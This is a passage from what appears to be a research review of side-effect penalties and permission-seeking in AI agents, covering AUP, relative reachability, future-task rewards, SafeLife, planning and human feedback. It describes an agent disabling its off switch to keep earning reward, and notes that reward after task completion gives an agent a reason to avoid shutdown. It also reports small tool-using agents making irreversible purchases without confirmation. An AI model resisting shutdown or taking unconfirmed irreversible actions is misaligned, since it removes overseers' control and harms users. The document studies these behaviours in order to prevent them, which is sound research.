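The size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary, so the method divides the penalty by a scale. If the rewards are all positive, the scale can be the total that the agent could earn after doing nothing:

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The complete reward for attainable utility preservation (AUP) is

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

Relative reachability is roughly a special case of attainable utility preservation (AUP). It uses one auxiliary reward function for each state, which gives 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and it penalises only decreases in the agent's ability to obtain these rewards. AUP allows richer goals and avoids computing reachability between every pair of states.

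It also makes the result depend on the auxiliary set. If the only auxiliary function rewards a clean rug at each step, crossing the rug destroys nearly all the attainable reward. The scaled penalty is then close to 1, and the robot takes the detour when λ is a little above 4. If the set contains only functions about the colour of the walls, crossing the rug adds no penalty. Turner and colleagues thought even random functions would help, so designers would not need to choose the perfect set, because they expected the ability to pursue one goal to be correlated with the ability to pursue many others.

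AUP uses the absolute difference because gains in ability can be a problem too. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to earn every auxiliary reward. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about desirable changes.

The off switch shows why AUP needs rollouts. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for each step that the agent stays on. If the agent waits at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. If the agent instead compares disabling the switch with actually being shut down, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 when γ is 0.996.

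### Future tasks

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues considered these penalties somewhat ad hoc. They started from a simpler idea, which is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown future task:

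r_future(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, which requires the agent to reach a particular goal state, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to get there from s. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the goal. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because 1 − γ is the assumed chance that the current task ends at each step. The weight β has the same role as λ.

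This basic version leads to interference. If a person is about to eat some food, every future task that involves the food will become impossible, so the agent can gain by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues formally defined this problem. The extra reward creates an interference incentive if, with the task reward removed, some policy does better than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

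They removed this incentive by sending a second, imaginary agent after the same future goal. It starts from the state b that the baseline policy would have reached after running from the beginning. The real agent gets credit only when both have arrived, so the last factor in the formula becomes

E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))].

If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the imaginary agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the food. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic world, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy.

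In that deterministic case, the future-task reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with inaction from the start. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the imaginary agent is five steps from a goal. If the real agent is at most five steps away, it receives 0.9⁵, about 0.59. If its side effects have left it seven steps away, it receives 0.9⁷, about 0.48. The difference, about 0.11, equals the relative reachability penalty for that goal. In the rug example, half of the possible future tasks need a clean rug. If γ is close to 1 and the current task ends at the door, crossing the rug reduces the reward by about β/2, so the detour is again better when β is above about 8.

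The proof doesn't cover environments where outcomes depend on chance. Krakovna and colleagues described a person who walks into a room and has a one-in-ten chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to knock it over, and should avoid breaking it otherwise. To do this, the agent would need to know which case it was in, and they saw no clear way to arrange that outside a simulator.

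All three methods measure the agent's own abilities, which only partly match what people value. In an article for the Future of Life Institute (2018), Krakovna accepted that some effects might matter even if they removed no future options. In a comment on a post by Krakovna, Turner gave the example of a vase on the other side of the planet, which would never affect the agent's ability to do anything. He also thought a penalty would need some knowledge of human values to weigh cats against pigeons. Planning researchers later turned to the abilities of other agents.

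### The gridworld tests

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. In a 2019 revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi belt, the vase on a belt and a box that the robot could push into a corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passed all three tests. Relative reachability without discounting also passed them when measured against inaction from the start, because it doesn't penalise lifting the vase off the belt, which the robot can reverse, so there is nothing to offset. The unreachability measure failed the box test with every baseline, because even the careful push to the right was irreversible and already brought the maximum penalty.

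Two of these tests, the sushi room and the vase room, mainly checked whether a penalty caused new problems, because the agent already scored 0.8 and 0.98 out of 1 without one. The researchers chose the scale of each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. That was reasonable for comparing the best version of each design, but a designer outside the laboratory usually has no such score to tune against.

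Turner and colleagues ran five tests with 30 random auxiliary functions. The full AUP agent passed all of them. Versions with a different baseline or a penalty only on losses each failed at least one. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and offsetting tests. Turner and colleagues attributed this to its baseline and its decrease-only measure, and expected it to pass with AUP's baseline and measure instead. In further trials, five random functions were enough to produce careful behaviour, which supports the idea that abilities are correlated, at least in such small worlds.

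The 2020 tests added puzzles in which the robot collects coins and may trap boxes against walls. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for reversibility trapped two boxes in the two-box puzzle and three in the three-box puzzle. Collecting a coin was already irreversible, so the agent lost no further reward by trapping boxes. The exact future-task method trapped none in the two-box puzzle but ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A neural-network approximation trapped 0.53 boxes per episode in the two-box puzzle and 1.04 in the three-box puzzle. In the same year, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to SafeLife, a much larger game.

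### Open design choices and later answers

Lindner and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021 and found problems with the baseline, the deviation measure and the scale. The most basic problem is that doing nothing is not always safe. An agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that on a winding road the baseline at each moment is a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. An expert could write a safe default policy, such as following the road, but would need to write one for each kind of task.

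Researchers still choose their defaults by hand. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) made the default action and the utility function explicit inputs to any question about harm, and rejected taking the worst result over all possible defaults. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) used the stepwise baseline for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave six years earlier.

Offsetting was also unsolved, and Lindner and colleagues objected to Krakovna's proposal of rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. A reward high enough to stop the agent undoing its work might also lead it to ignore other damage in those states. Some tasks have no finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown. They suggested instead using a causal graph to identify the effects that follow from reaching the goal, such as the vase being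 safe. The agent would leave those effects in place but could undo any others. They did not know how to extend this to tasks without a goal state.

Charlie Griffin and colleagues took another approach in *All’s Well That Ends Well* (2022). As Naiff and Goel describe it, the penalty at each step is the change in distance from the baseline:

γ d(sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ, bₜ).

When the agent adds up these penalties with the usual discount, the intermediate terms cancel. If the agent starts at the baseline, only γᵀ d(s_T, b_T) remains, where T is the final step. A robot that opens a door and then closes it incurs no total penalty. But if the baseline is inaction from the start, the robot that rescued the vase can lower its total penalty by letting the vase break, so the cancellation does not by itself separate wanted from unwanted offsetting.

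A related difficulty is that rollouts usually simulate the agent doing nothing after its current action, so an agent considering a jump cannot account for how it would land. Lindner and colleagues proposed simulating the agent's own policy instead. Schimpf and Fluri doubted that long rollouts could work outside simple environments, because prediction errors accumulate.

Chaotic environments make comparison with a baseline unreliable. If a small movement eventually changes the weather, almost every action leads to a world very different from the baseline. A high λ then stops the agent from acting, while a low λ permits real damage as well as these incidental changes. The problem gets worse as the agent's predictions improve, because it can foresee more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing probability distributions over futures instead of single futures. A robot's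 footsteps would hardly change the chance of a storm when averaged over all the other disturbances in the world, but a factory explosion would still make a clear difference. They knew of no working method for this, and two years later Naiff and Goel still treated predictable impact as an open problem.

Even a perfect measure of change doesn't show which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagined an AI system running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting λ cannot fix this, because any value either shuts the plant down or leaves the toxic reaction attractive. AUP can take values into account through its auxiliary functions, but then the designer has to specify those values, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Schimpf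 and Fluri added that a large impact is sometimes necessary, and that none of the three methods distinguishes good large impacts from bad ones.

Designers must still choose λ. They often start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent completes its task. Lindner and colleagues warned that the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from inaction to harm. AUP provides one reference point. If the auxiliary rewards are all positive and finishing the task earns a reward of 1, an agent that loses all its abilities on finishing receives 1 − λ, so it never finishes when λ is above 1. This helps to rule out values that are too high, but doesn't identify a safe one.

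Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derived a weight from a definite problem. Their agent starts with only an estimate of the true reward function and has a fixed probability p of learning it at each step. The best policy before then balances the estimated reward against the ability to pursue the goals that the agent may later receive, and the weight on that ability is

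λ = p / (1 − p).

If the designers expect to correct the agent after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and λ is 1/9. If they expect to do so after two steps, λ is 1. The sooner the correction, the more reason the agent has to keep its options open, because it will spend more of its time pursuing the true goal. Designers previously had to guess λ, but now they might be able to derive it from an estimate of the time until correction. They also need a probability distribution over possible goals. The formula still has a term for inaction, but the agent cannot affect that term, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Protection against interference would therefore have to come from elsewhere.

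A more recent method, from Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjusts λ while the agent is working, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a safe one. It replaces AUP's auxiliary functions with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below a target the user sets, and in tests on coding tasks and text games, the measured rates closely matched the targets. The guarantee holds only if somebody notices each harm and the agent has a safe enough default action to fall back on. It also limits only the average rate of harm, so it is better suited to mistakes that people can tolerate occasionally than to preventing a single disaster.

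Penalties also prevent some useful work, even when the harm is known in advance. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, a penalty on harmful favours nearly halved the rate of those favours, to 24.1%, but the overall rate of favours and the success rate of the agents asking for help each fell by seven percentage points.

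## What the agent knows about its world

A robot may soil a rug because its model leaves out the stain or because its goal does. Impact penalties address an incomplete goal by giving the agent a reason to avoid damage, but they work only if the agent can represent that damage. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues objected that agents outside the laboratory often cannot represent it. They wrote that attainable-utility and future-task methods "assume that the agent's state representation is sufficient to calculate the deviations", and they thought that penalties based on a baseline state relied just as heavily on this assumption.

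### When the rug is not in the model

Suppose that the box-pushing robot's state records only the positions of the robot and the box. Write φ(w) for the robot's description of a real situation w. Two situations that differ only in the condition of the rug then have the same description:

φ(room with a clean rug) = φ(room with a soiled rug).

An impact penalty compares states as the model describes them, so a stain on a rug that the model omits cannot change the penalty. For example, relative reachability without discounting gives both routes a deviation of 0 in this smaller model, because the robot can reach every arrangement of itself and the box both before it sets off and after taking either route. The straight route therefore costs 10 and the detour 14 for every value of λ, so the robot crosses the rug. When the model included the rug, the robot took the detour for any λ above 8.

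AUP fails for the same reason. The designer defines its auxiliary rewards over the robot's states, so none of them can reward a clean rug. AUP may penalize movement a little, but that penalty is unrelated to the stain and may be larger for the longer route. A future-task reward also can't include a task that needs a clean rug. Changing the baseline doesn't help, because the baseline is another state in the same model.

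Some newer methods have the same limit because of how they define side effects. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change chosen parts of their surroundings while leaving the rest alone. It measures side effects as the expected number of other state variables that differ at the end, so it doesn't count changes to features that aren't state variables.

### What feedback can still teach

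An owner who can see the rug can teach even this robot to avoid it by objecting whenever the robot pushes the box over a square that the rug covers. The robot doesn't know what is wrong with those squares, but it knows where they are, so it can learn a penalty for pushing the box there. It will then take the detour if the owner lets it lose at least 4 on its task. The framework in the journal paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues allows this because it attaches penalties to pairs of states and actions, and the robot's location is part of the state.

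The lesson applies only to those squares. If the owner moves the rug, the robot will drive round the bare floor where it used to be and may push the box over the rug in its new place. In their experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues instead trained the penalty on the surface type and on whether the robot was pushing the box.

They then removed the surface type and repeated the tests. The robot was penalized for pushing in some places and not in others, but it could not tell these cases apart, so the feedback could look contradictory. It became worse at avoiding side effects. At best, such a robot can learn an average penalty for pushing, which favors the straight route because the detour involves more pushing. The researchers found a similar problem in a driving test when they trained only on the car's speed, leaving out puddles and pedestrians.

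The objection about missing features therefore also applies to feedback, as the survey acknowledged. But feedback needs only a feature that distinguishes the harmful cases, which can be a position if the furniture doesn't move. For an impact penalty to work, the state must include the damage itself or some consequence of it.

The journal paper also compared feedback with a modified version of relative reachability. Saisubramanian and colleagues could not run the original because its assumptions did not hold for their robot, so they calculated the deviation using a model of side effects learned by asking about random states and actions. This version did badly however many questions they allowed, while their own method greatly reduced side effects after 500 questions. When they gave the penalty a perfect model of side effects, it did much better and sometimes came close to an agent with complete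 knowledge. This supports their view that lack of knowledge was the main limit. It is weaker evidence about relative reachability itself, because they had replaced the part that measures reachability.

### SafeLife and the learned encoding

The alignment side's best reply is an experiment in which nobody told the agent which features mattered. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. The agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells. It can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it, because no cell appears or dies in the eight squares around the agent. SafeLife has billions of states, while the rooms used in earlier tests of AUP had dozens.

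The tasks rewarded the agent for adding grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The reward ignored green cells, which stood for things that people would want left alone. The side-effect score measured how far the arrangement of green cells at the end of each episode was from the one that would have resulted if the agent had never interfered. Disturbing one green pattern usually added about 4 to the score.

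AUP needs an auxiliary reward, and random rewards of the kind used in small rooms would have been too hard to learn in a world of this size. Turner and colleagues generated one in three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used the resulting screens to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each screen to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward.
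2. For the next million steps, the agent learned how much of that reward it could obtain after each action.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, it trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

They compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty and were trained with the standard learning algorithms PPO and DQN. The third used AUP with a random formula in place of the autoencoder. The fourth, called Naive, was penalized for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the episode.

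| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | The Naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Add grey cells, with more green cells about | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, but less reward than AUP |
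| Add grey cells while generators randomly create yellow ones | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, and in two of them the AUP agent earned more reward than the agent without a penalty. Turner and colleagues had not expected one auxiliary reward to be enough. They again suspected that the agent's abilities to earn different rewards are correlated, so damage would change its ability to earn almost any one of them. But four or eight auxiliary rewards worked badly, the opposite of what they had found in small rooms, and they could not fully explain why. The method was also sensitive to λ. The agent became more cautious with a final value of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

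The experiment shows that a designer doesn't have to name the things worth protecting, but not that AUP protects things missing from the agent's representation. The green cells appeared both on the screens that the autoencoder compressed for the auxiliary reward and in the game's internal state, which was used for all the other learning. The score counted only green cells, so it didn't measure other kinds of damage. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, although in further trials AUP still reduced side effects when every episode used a new level. They had not tested AUP in worlds that the agent can only partly observe.

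Nobody checked which features of each screen affected the single number. If an encoding gives a clean rug and a soiled one the same number, AUP can protect the rug only if the stain affects something else that the encoding captures. A broken bridge would probably have such an effect, since it cuts the agent off from places that look different, but a stain changes little except the rug. The random formula reduced side effects by 48% in the task with generators but only slightly in the others, which suggests that the encoding matters.

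Agents increasingly plan with models learned from images, and these models also compress what they observe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of the risks, requires a state to keep the distinctions on which the safety-relevant consequences of actions depend. It warns that reward and safety can need different representations. An encoding good enough for pushing boxes may therefore leave out information the agent needs to protect rugs.

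### A world where nothing else moves

The Naive agent kept side effects low in the three tasks where the board changed only if the agent changed it. In the task with random generators, it wandered and usually earned nothing. Turner and colleagues explained that on a static board, the board's distance from its starting state closely correlates with the damage to green cells.

Amodei and colleagues called penalising distance from the starting state a "very naive approach", because it leads the agent to interfere with changes it didn't cause. Klassen and colleagues began with the same baseline when they brought side effects into STRIPS planning. They noted that its naivety is less apparent there, because classical planning normally "excludes the possibility of actions by other actors" and all other outside events. If only the agent can change the world, the world would stay in its starting state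 if the agent did nothing, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same and there is nothing for the agent to interfere with.

Their simplest planner looks for the plan that changes the fewest facts not mentioned in the goal. In the rug example, the goal is to have the box at the door. Every successful plan has at least one side effect, because the box is no longer in its old place. Crossing the rug adds another. Leaving the robot somewhere new adds two more, since one fact about its position becomes false and another becomes true. The best plan therefore pushes the box round the rug and then drives the robot back to where it started. The planner ignores action costs, so it would do this even if the detour cost 1,400. It also needs a fact about the rug, because without one the two routes have the same number of side effects.

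The model assumes a static world, but real rooms can change while the robot is working. Suppose someone puts a cup on the table. The original plan does nothing about the cup, because the planner did not foresee it. But if the robot replans and still compares the room with its original state, removing the cup will reduce the number of changes. The robot can avoid this by using the room's current state as the new starting state, but then it no longer counts any damage it has already done.

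### When models and goals come from different people

Classical planning also assumed that the goal specified everything that mattered. Klassen and colleagues argued in their 2022 position paper that this worked because the same people usually wrote the model and the goal together, for one task. The model contained the facts the task needed, and the goal specified which of them should change. If the model had no vases, no plan could break one in the model, but a real robot could still break one.

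Learned models separate the two jobs. A program extracts the model from data, and someone who may never have studied it writes the goal. Klassen and colleagues listed six ways in which that person might leave something out. Applied to the rug, they are:

1. The owner doesn't realise or forgets that pushing a box can soil a rug. Building the model by hand might have forced the owner to think about it.
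2. The owner understands the room and the model but misjudges how they correspond. The model may have a fact called "clean" that covers crumbs but not stains. This can lead to a wrong goal as well as an incomplete one.
3. The model has a suitable fact about the rug, but the owner doesn't know that it exists.
4. The model has no fact about the rug, so the owner cannot mention it in the goal, at least not directly.
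5. The model has the fact but wrongly predicts that pushing a box leaves the rug clean, so the owner sees no need to protect it.
6. The owner asks for the box to be at the door and expects the robot to use common sense about everything in between.

Better instructions would help in most of these cases, but not when the agent lacks a relevant fact or makes a wrong prediction. Klassen and colleagues recognised that an incomplete goal might not be the main problem when the prediction is wrong. They set inaccurate models aside and referred readers to Saisubramanian and colleagues.

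Planning researchers thus start from two different assumptions about what the agent knows. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume the agent doesn't know about the harm and ask how it can find out, while Klassen and colleagues assume it can predict the change but has a goal that doesn't mention it. On this question, Klassen and colleagues are closer to Amodei and to Turner than to the other planning researchers.

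Klassen and colleagues also saw an advantage in learned models. A general-purpose model might contain thousands of facts that nobody thought of when writing the goal, including facts about rugs and vases. A planner could then detect a side effect that its user had overlooked. For this to work, the learning program would have to find a rich vocabulary and learn more about each action than a particular task requires. They had not tested the idea on learned models, since they had written the relevant facts into their test problems by hand. They suggested that if the facts are missing, a planner could offer several different plans and let the user choose. An owner shown both routes could pick the detour to spare a rug that the planner cannot represent, but somebody would have to look at the plans every time.

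Current systems that learn their models depend heavily on the data. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns STRIPS-style models from images and also uses negative evidence, a trusted list of state-action pairs that never occur. With this list, the models learned for two dinner-table problems allowed only 9 and 13 of the listed pairs. Without it, they allowed 6,864 and 6,893, and planning performance was poor. These errors are about which actions are possible, not what they damage. But if a program learns facts in order to predict which actions are possible, a fact about a stain may be of little use, because a stained rug doesn't stop the robot from doing anything.

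### Telling an agent what its tools do

With language-model agents, people can again write down the effects of actions. These agents act by calling tools, such as functions that send an email or cancel an order, and a tool's maker can state what the tool does. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested whether small open models act safely with such tools. They built a simulated office and labelled each tool "pure" (it only calculates), "read", "write" (it makes a change that someone can correct later) or "destructive" (it makes a change that nobody can undo). They also listed the resources each tool reads and writes, much as STRIPS lists what an action adds and deletes.

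To label the actions, they had to decide which people to consider. They labelled sending an email destructive because the recipient will have read it, although a model of the sender's mailbox alone would include only the added message.

By default, the agent did not see the labels. Instead, it received written rules, including one to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. A program replayed each run and used the labels to check for three faults: an irreversible action without confirmation, a repeated action that should happen only once, and a change to something the agent had not read first. A task also failed if anything outside the goal had changed.

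Before training, a model with four billion parameters completed 53% of 498 office tasks. It took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation and changed unrelated items in 10% of the tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych trained it on correct examples, which raised its success rate to 99% and almost eliminated the safety faults. On 775 harder office tasks, some of unfamiliar kinds, its success rate rose from 52% to about 81%, and faults fell from 0.15 to 0.004 per task.

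The third test used 547 online-shopping tasks with 17 tools absent from the model's training. The success rate rose from 74% to 83%, but the number of purchases, cancellations and refunds made without confirmation rose from 7 to 24. The model had learned to ask before using particular office tools, and this behaviour generalized poorly to the shopping tools.

Kovalenko and Redchych tried to fix this by adding the labels to the tool descriptions. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated training examples, so that the model could not rely on names. Unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19. Safety faults also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. The share of purchases made after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Since they changed the labels and the names together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

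This agent had a rule against the harm and a label that identified the harmful tools, yet it still often paid without asking. Neither an incomplete model nor an underspecified goal fully explains that. The untrained model had asked more reliably in the shop, even without labels, so training seems to have weakened an existing habit. By contrast, the language-model agents in *The Helpful Agent Problem* did about half as many harmful favours once an automatic check identified the code they had broken. The experiments used different agents and tasks, but a report of specific damage may be easier to act on than a general warning about a tool.

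Many real tools already carry similar labels under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models, but under that standard the labels are only hints. Kovalenko and Redchych tested no model with more than four billion parameters, and larger models may make better use of the labels. The pattern held in three other small models, which each took one or two unconfirmed irreversible actions in the shop before training, and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards.

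## What people are asked to supply

An agent that can predict it will leave a stain still needs to know whether anyone minds, and how much extra time or cost they would accept to avoid it. Planning researchers mostly get this information from the agent's user, while alignment researchers mostly try to do without it and ask the designer to set up a general penalty for side effects instead.

### Asking permission before changing anything

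In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh designed an agent that changes nothing without permission. They observed that a user often lacks "the time, patience, or foresight" to say what an agent may change, and may wrongly assume that it has common sense about cats and vases. But they thought asking about every object would be unbearably tedious, so their agent has to choose the few questions that matter most.

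The agent describes the world with features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet, and sorts them into three sets. It may change the free features and must not change the locked ones. It doesn't know what the user thinks about the unknown features, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. Zhang and colleagues find the best plan under this rule with linear programming. The variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and the safety rule is

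x(s, a) = 0 for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

In the rug example, a robot with no instructions about the rug therefore takes the detour, even if the owner would not have minded a stain. The detour has a plan cost of 14 instead of 10, and the robot could have avoided the difference by asking the owner one question.

Suppose the room also contains a plant and a lamp. A third route costs 12, but the robot has to push the plant aside to take it, and no good route goes near the lamp. If the owner permits everything, the best route crosses the rug. If only the rug is locked, the third route is best, and if the plant is locked too, the detour is best. The robot never gains by touching the lamp, so it has no reason to ask about it.

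Zhang and colleagues' algorithm finds the relevant features by planning as if everything were permitted. It records which unknown features the plan changes, locks some of them and plans again. In the worst case, it has to plan once for every subset of the relevant features, but it can often skip a subset because an earlier plan already leaves those features unchanged. In an office with four relevant features (a carpet, a door and two boxes), it skipped 11 of the 16 subsets.

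The agent may then interrupt the user once, with a question about k features. Let u(Q, C) be the reward of the best safe plan after the agent asks about the features in Q, if the user would in fact permit changes to those in C. The maximum regret of a question is the most that the agent could lose by asking it instead of a different one:

MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where Q′ is any question about k features. The agent asks the question with the lowest maximum regret, which is the minimax-regret choice. If the robot can ask about only one feature, the costs are as follows.

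| What the owner would permit | Cost after asking about the rug | Cost after asking about the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 14 |
| Only soiling the rug | 10 | 14 |
| Only moving the plant | 14 | 12 |
| Both | 10 | 12 |

Asking about the rug can turn out at most 2 worse than asking about the plant, which happens when the owner would permit only the plant to be moved. Asking about the plant can turn out 4 worse than asking about the rug, so the robot asks about the rug.

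Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is. If the owner has a 1% chance of permitting a stain and a 90% chance of letting the robot move the plant, asking about the rug saves only 0.04 on average and asking about the plant saves 1.8, but the robot still asks about the rug. An agent that knows something about its owner would do better to use these probabilities, but an agent in an unfamiliar building may not know them.

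Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets placed at random on a six-by-six grid. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and found them much faster. They also tested a simpler method that builds the question in steps. At each step, it finds the plan the robot would lose most by missing and adds all the unknown features that plan changes. The simpler method often did as well as the first when the robot could ask about very few carpets, and random questions did well when it could ask about nearly all of them. The first method helped most in between, for instance when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. The tests measured worst-case regret and didn't involve real people, so they don't show how well people would answer.

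The agent can safely take shortcuts in choosing its questions, because it still changes only what it has permission to change. A poor question just leaves it with a slower plan. Zhang and colleagues also allowed more detailed permissions. For example, a user might let the robot open a door if it closes it by the end, which resembles Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint. They assumed that the agent can't use permission for one feature to infer anything about another, although an owner who protects one box will often protect them all. In that case, they suggested, the agent could ask about one box and apply the answer to the rest.

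### When no safe route is known

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the agent already has. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) studied an agent that starts without one, because every route to the goal changes something the agent doesn't know it may change. Standing still would be safe, so they also required the agent to reach its goal.

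This agent asks about one feature at a time and moves it to the free or the locked set after each answer. It stops when it has found a safe plan or proved that none exists. If none exists, it tells the user that it can't reach the goal safely. It aims to ask as few questions as possible on average, given a prior probability that the user will permit each change. It doesn't use minimax regret, because that calculation requires a known safe plan as a fallback.

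An agent can sometimes need fewer questions on average if it first asks about a change that the user is less likely to allow. In one of their examples, both routes to the goal change the same feature, say a hall carpet. One route also soils a blue rug, and the other soils a green rug. The chance of permission is 0.5 for the carpet and 0.6 for each rug. An agent that starts with the change most likely to be allowed asks about a rug and needs 2.24 questions on average. An agent that starts with the carpet needs only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

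To find such questions cheaply, Zhang and colleagues scored each feature by how much an answer would help to prove either outcome. A blocking set is a smallest possible group of features whose locking would close every route. Here there are two, the carpet alone and the two rugs together. A safe route exists if each blocking set contains a free feature, and no safe route exists if every route needs a locked one. With p as the probability of permission, the score is

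p × (share of blocking sets containing the feature) + (1 − p) × (share of routes needing the feature).

The carpet is in one of the two blocking sets and both routes need it, so it scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Each rug scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the agent asks about the carpet first.

In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, an agent that chose its questions using this score, or a more elaborate version of it, needed nearly as few questions as one using the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question, and computing either score took far less time. Once the agent has a safe plan, it can use the 2018 method to ask for permission to follow a better one.

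Stopping is sensible if the only route would crush a box of glassware, but less so if a rug covers the whole floor and the owner would tolerate some dirt. Saisubramanian and colleagues objected that agents that stop in such cases are unsuitable when people expect them to finish the job with as little harm as possible. Permission is also all or nothing. The owner can say whether the robot may soil the rug, but not that it should go round if that takes only a little longer.

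### Learning from objections

The agent in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, which the 2022 journal paper developed further, starts with no information about what people object to. It collects feedback on its actions and trains a model to predict the penalty for actions that nobody has commented on. It then replans using the predicted penalties. The researchers compared several forms of feedback, which place different demands on people.

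| Feedback | What a person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Gives the exact penalty for an action in a randomly chosen state | People rarely know exact penalties |
| Strict approval | Rejects every action that has a negative side effect | The agent can't tell mild harm from severe harm |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | The agent doesn't learn about mild harm |
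| Corrections | Watches the agent, stops it and names an acceptable action | Somebody has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task a few times | The agent learns nothing about places the person didn't visit |
| Exploration | Gives no feedback while the agent tries actions and receives penalties | A designer must set the penalties in a simulator, or the agent must risk real harm |

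Approvals, corrections and demonstrations don't give exact penalties, so the agent records a penalty of zero for an acceptable action and the largest penalty in the problem for an unacceptable one.

This creates false objections. When a person corrects the agent, the agent assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable. If the owner stops the robot at the edge of the rug and tells it to turn left, the robot also concludes that turning right is harmful, though the floor there may be bare. Demonstrations cause the same mistake wherever the person happens to act differently from the agent's plan. An owner who walks down the left side of a corridor out of habit appears to object to the right side.

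Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the formats with simulated feedback in box-pushing and driving problems on 15-by-15 grids. Each harmful action had a penalty of 5 or 10. In the driving problem, a car that drove fast through a puddle splashed water, and the penalty was 10 if a pedestrian was nearby. Driving slowly avoided the splash but doubled the cost of each move.

Corrections needed the fewest examples, but they required a person to watch the agent constantly. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced side effects with 500 examples. Lenient approval did worse because it left out the mild harms. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but more of them didn't always help. They contained too few examples of harm, and some showed a route the agent was not allowed to take because it was too slow.

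The ranking changed when the agent could not avoid all harm. Strict approval became less useful, because an agent choosing between two bad actions needs information about which is worse. Demonstrations caught up with the other formats. No format was best in every case, so it makes sense to combine them, as *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* later did in the same line of work.

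The researchers also mapped where each format gathered its information. Formats that sampled states at random covered most of the driving grid, while exploring agents stayed close to their usual route. Exploration still worked because an agent mainly needs to know about harm in the places it is likely to visit. An agent that later receives a different task may lack information about the places where the new task takes it.

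### A budget for avoiding harm

A learned penalty tells the agent which actions people dislike. The agent also needs to know how much of its task performance it may give up to avoid them. *A Multi-Objective Approach* and the journal paper use a lexicographic ordering with slack, in which the agent optimises its first objective and then uses a permitted loss on it to improve the second. Let V* be the best expected reward for the task and V^π the task reward under policy π. The agent may use any policy for which

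V* − V^π ≤ δ,

where δ is the slack. Among these policies, it chooses the one with the lowest penalty for side effects.

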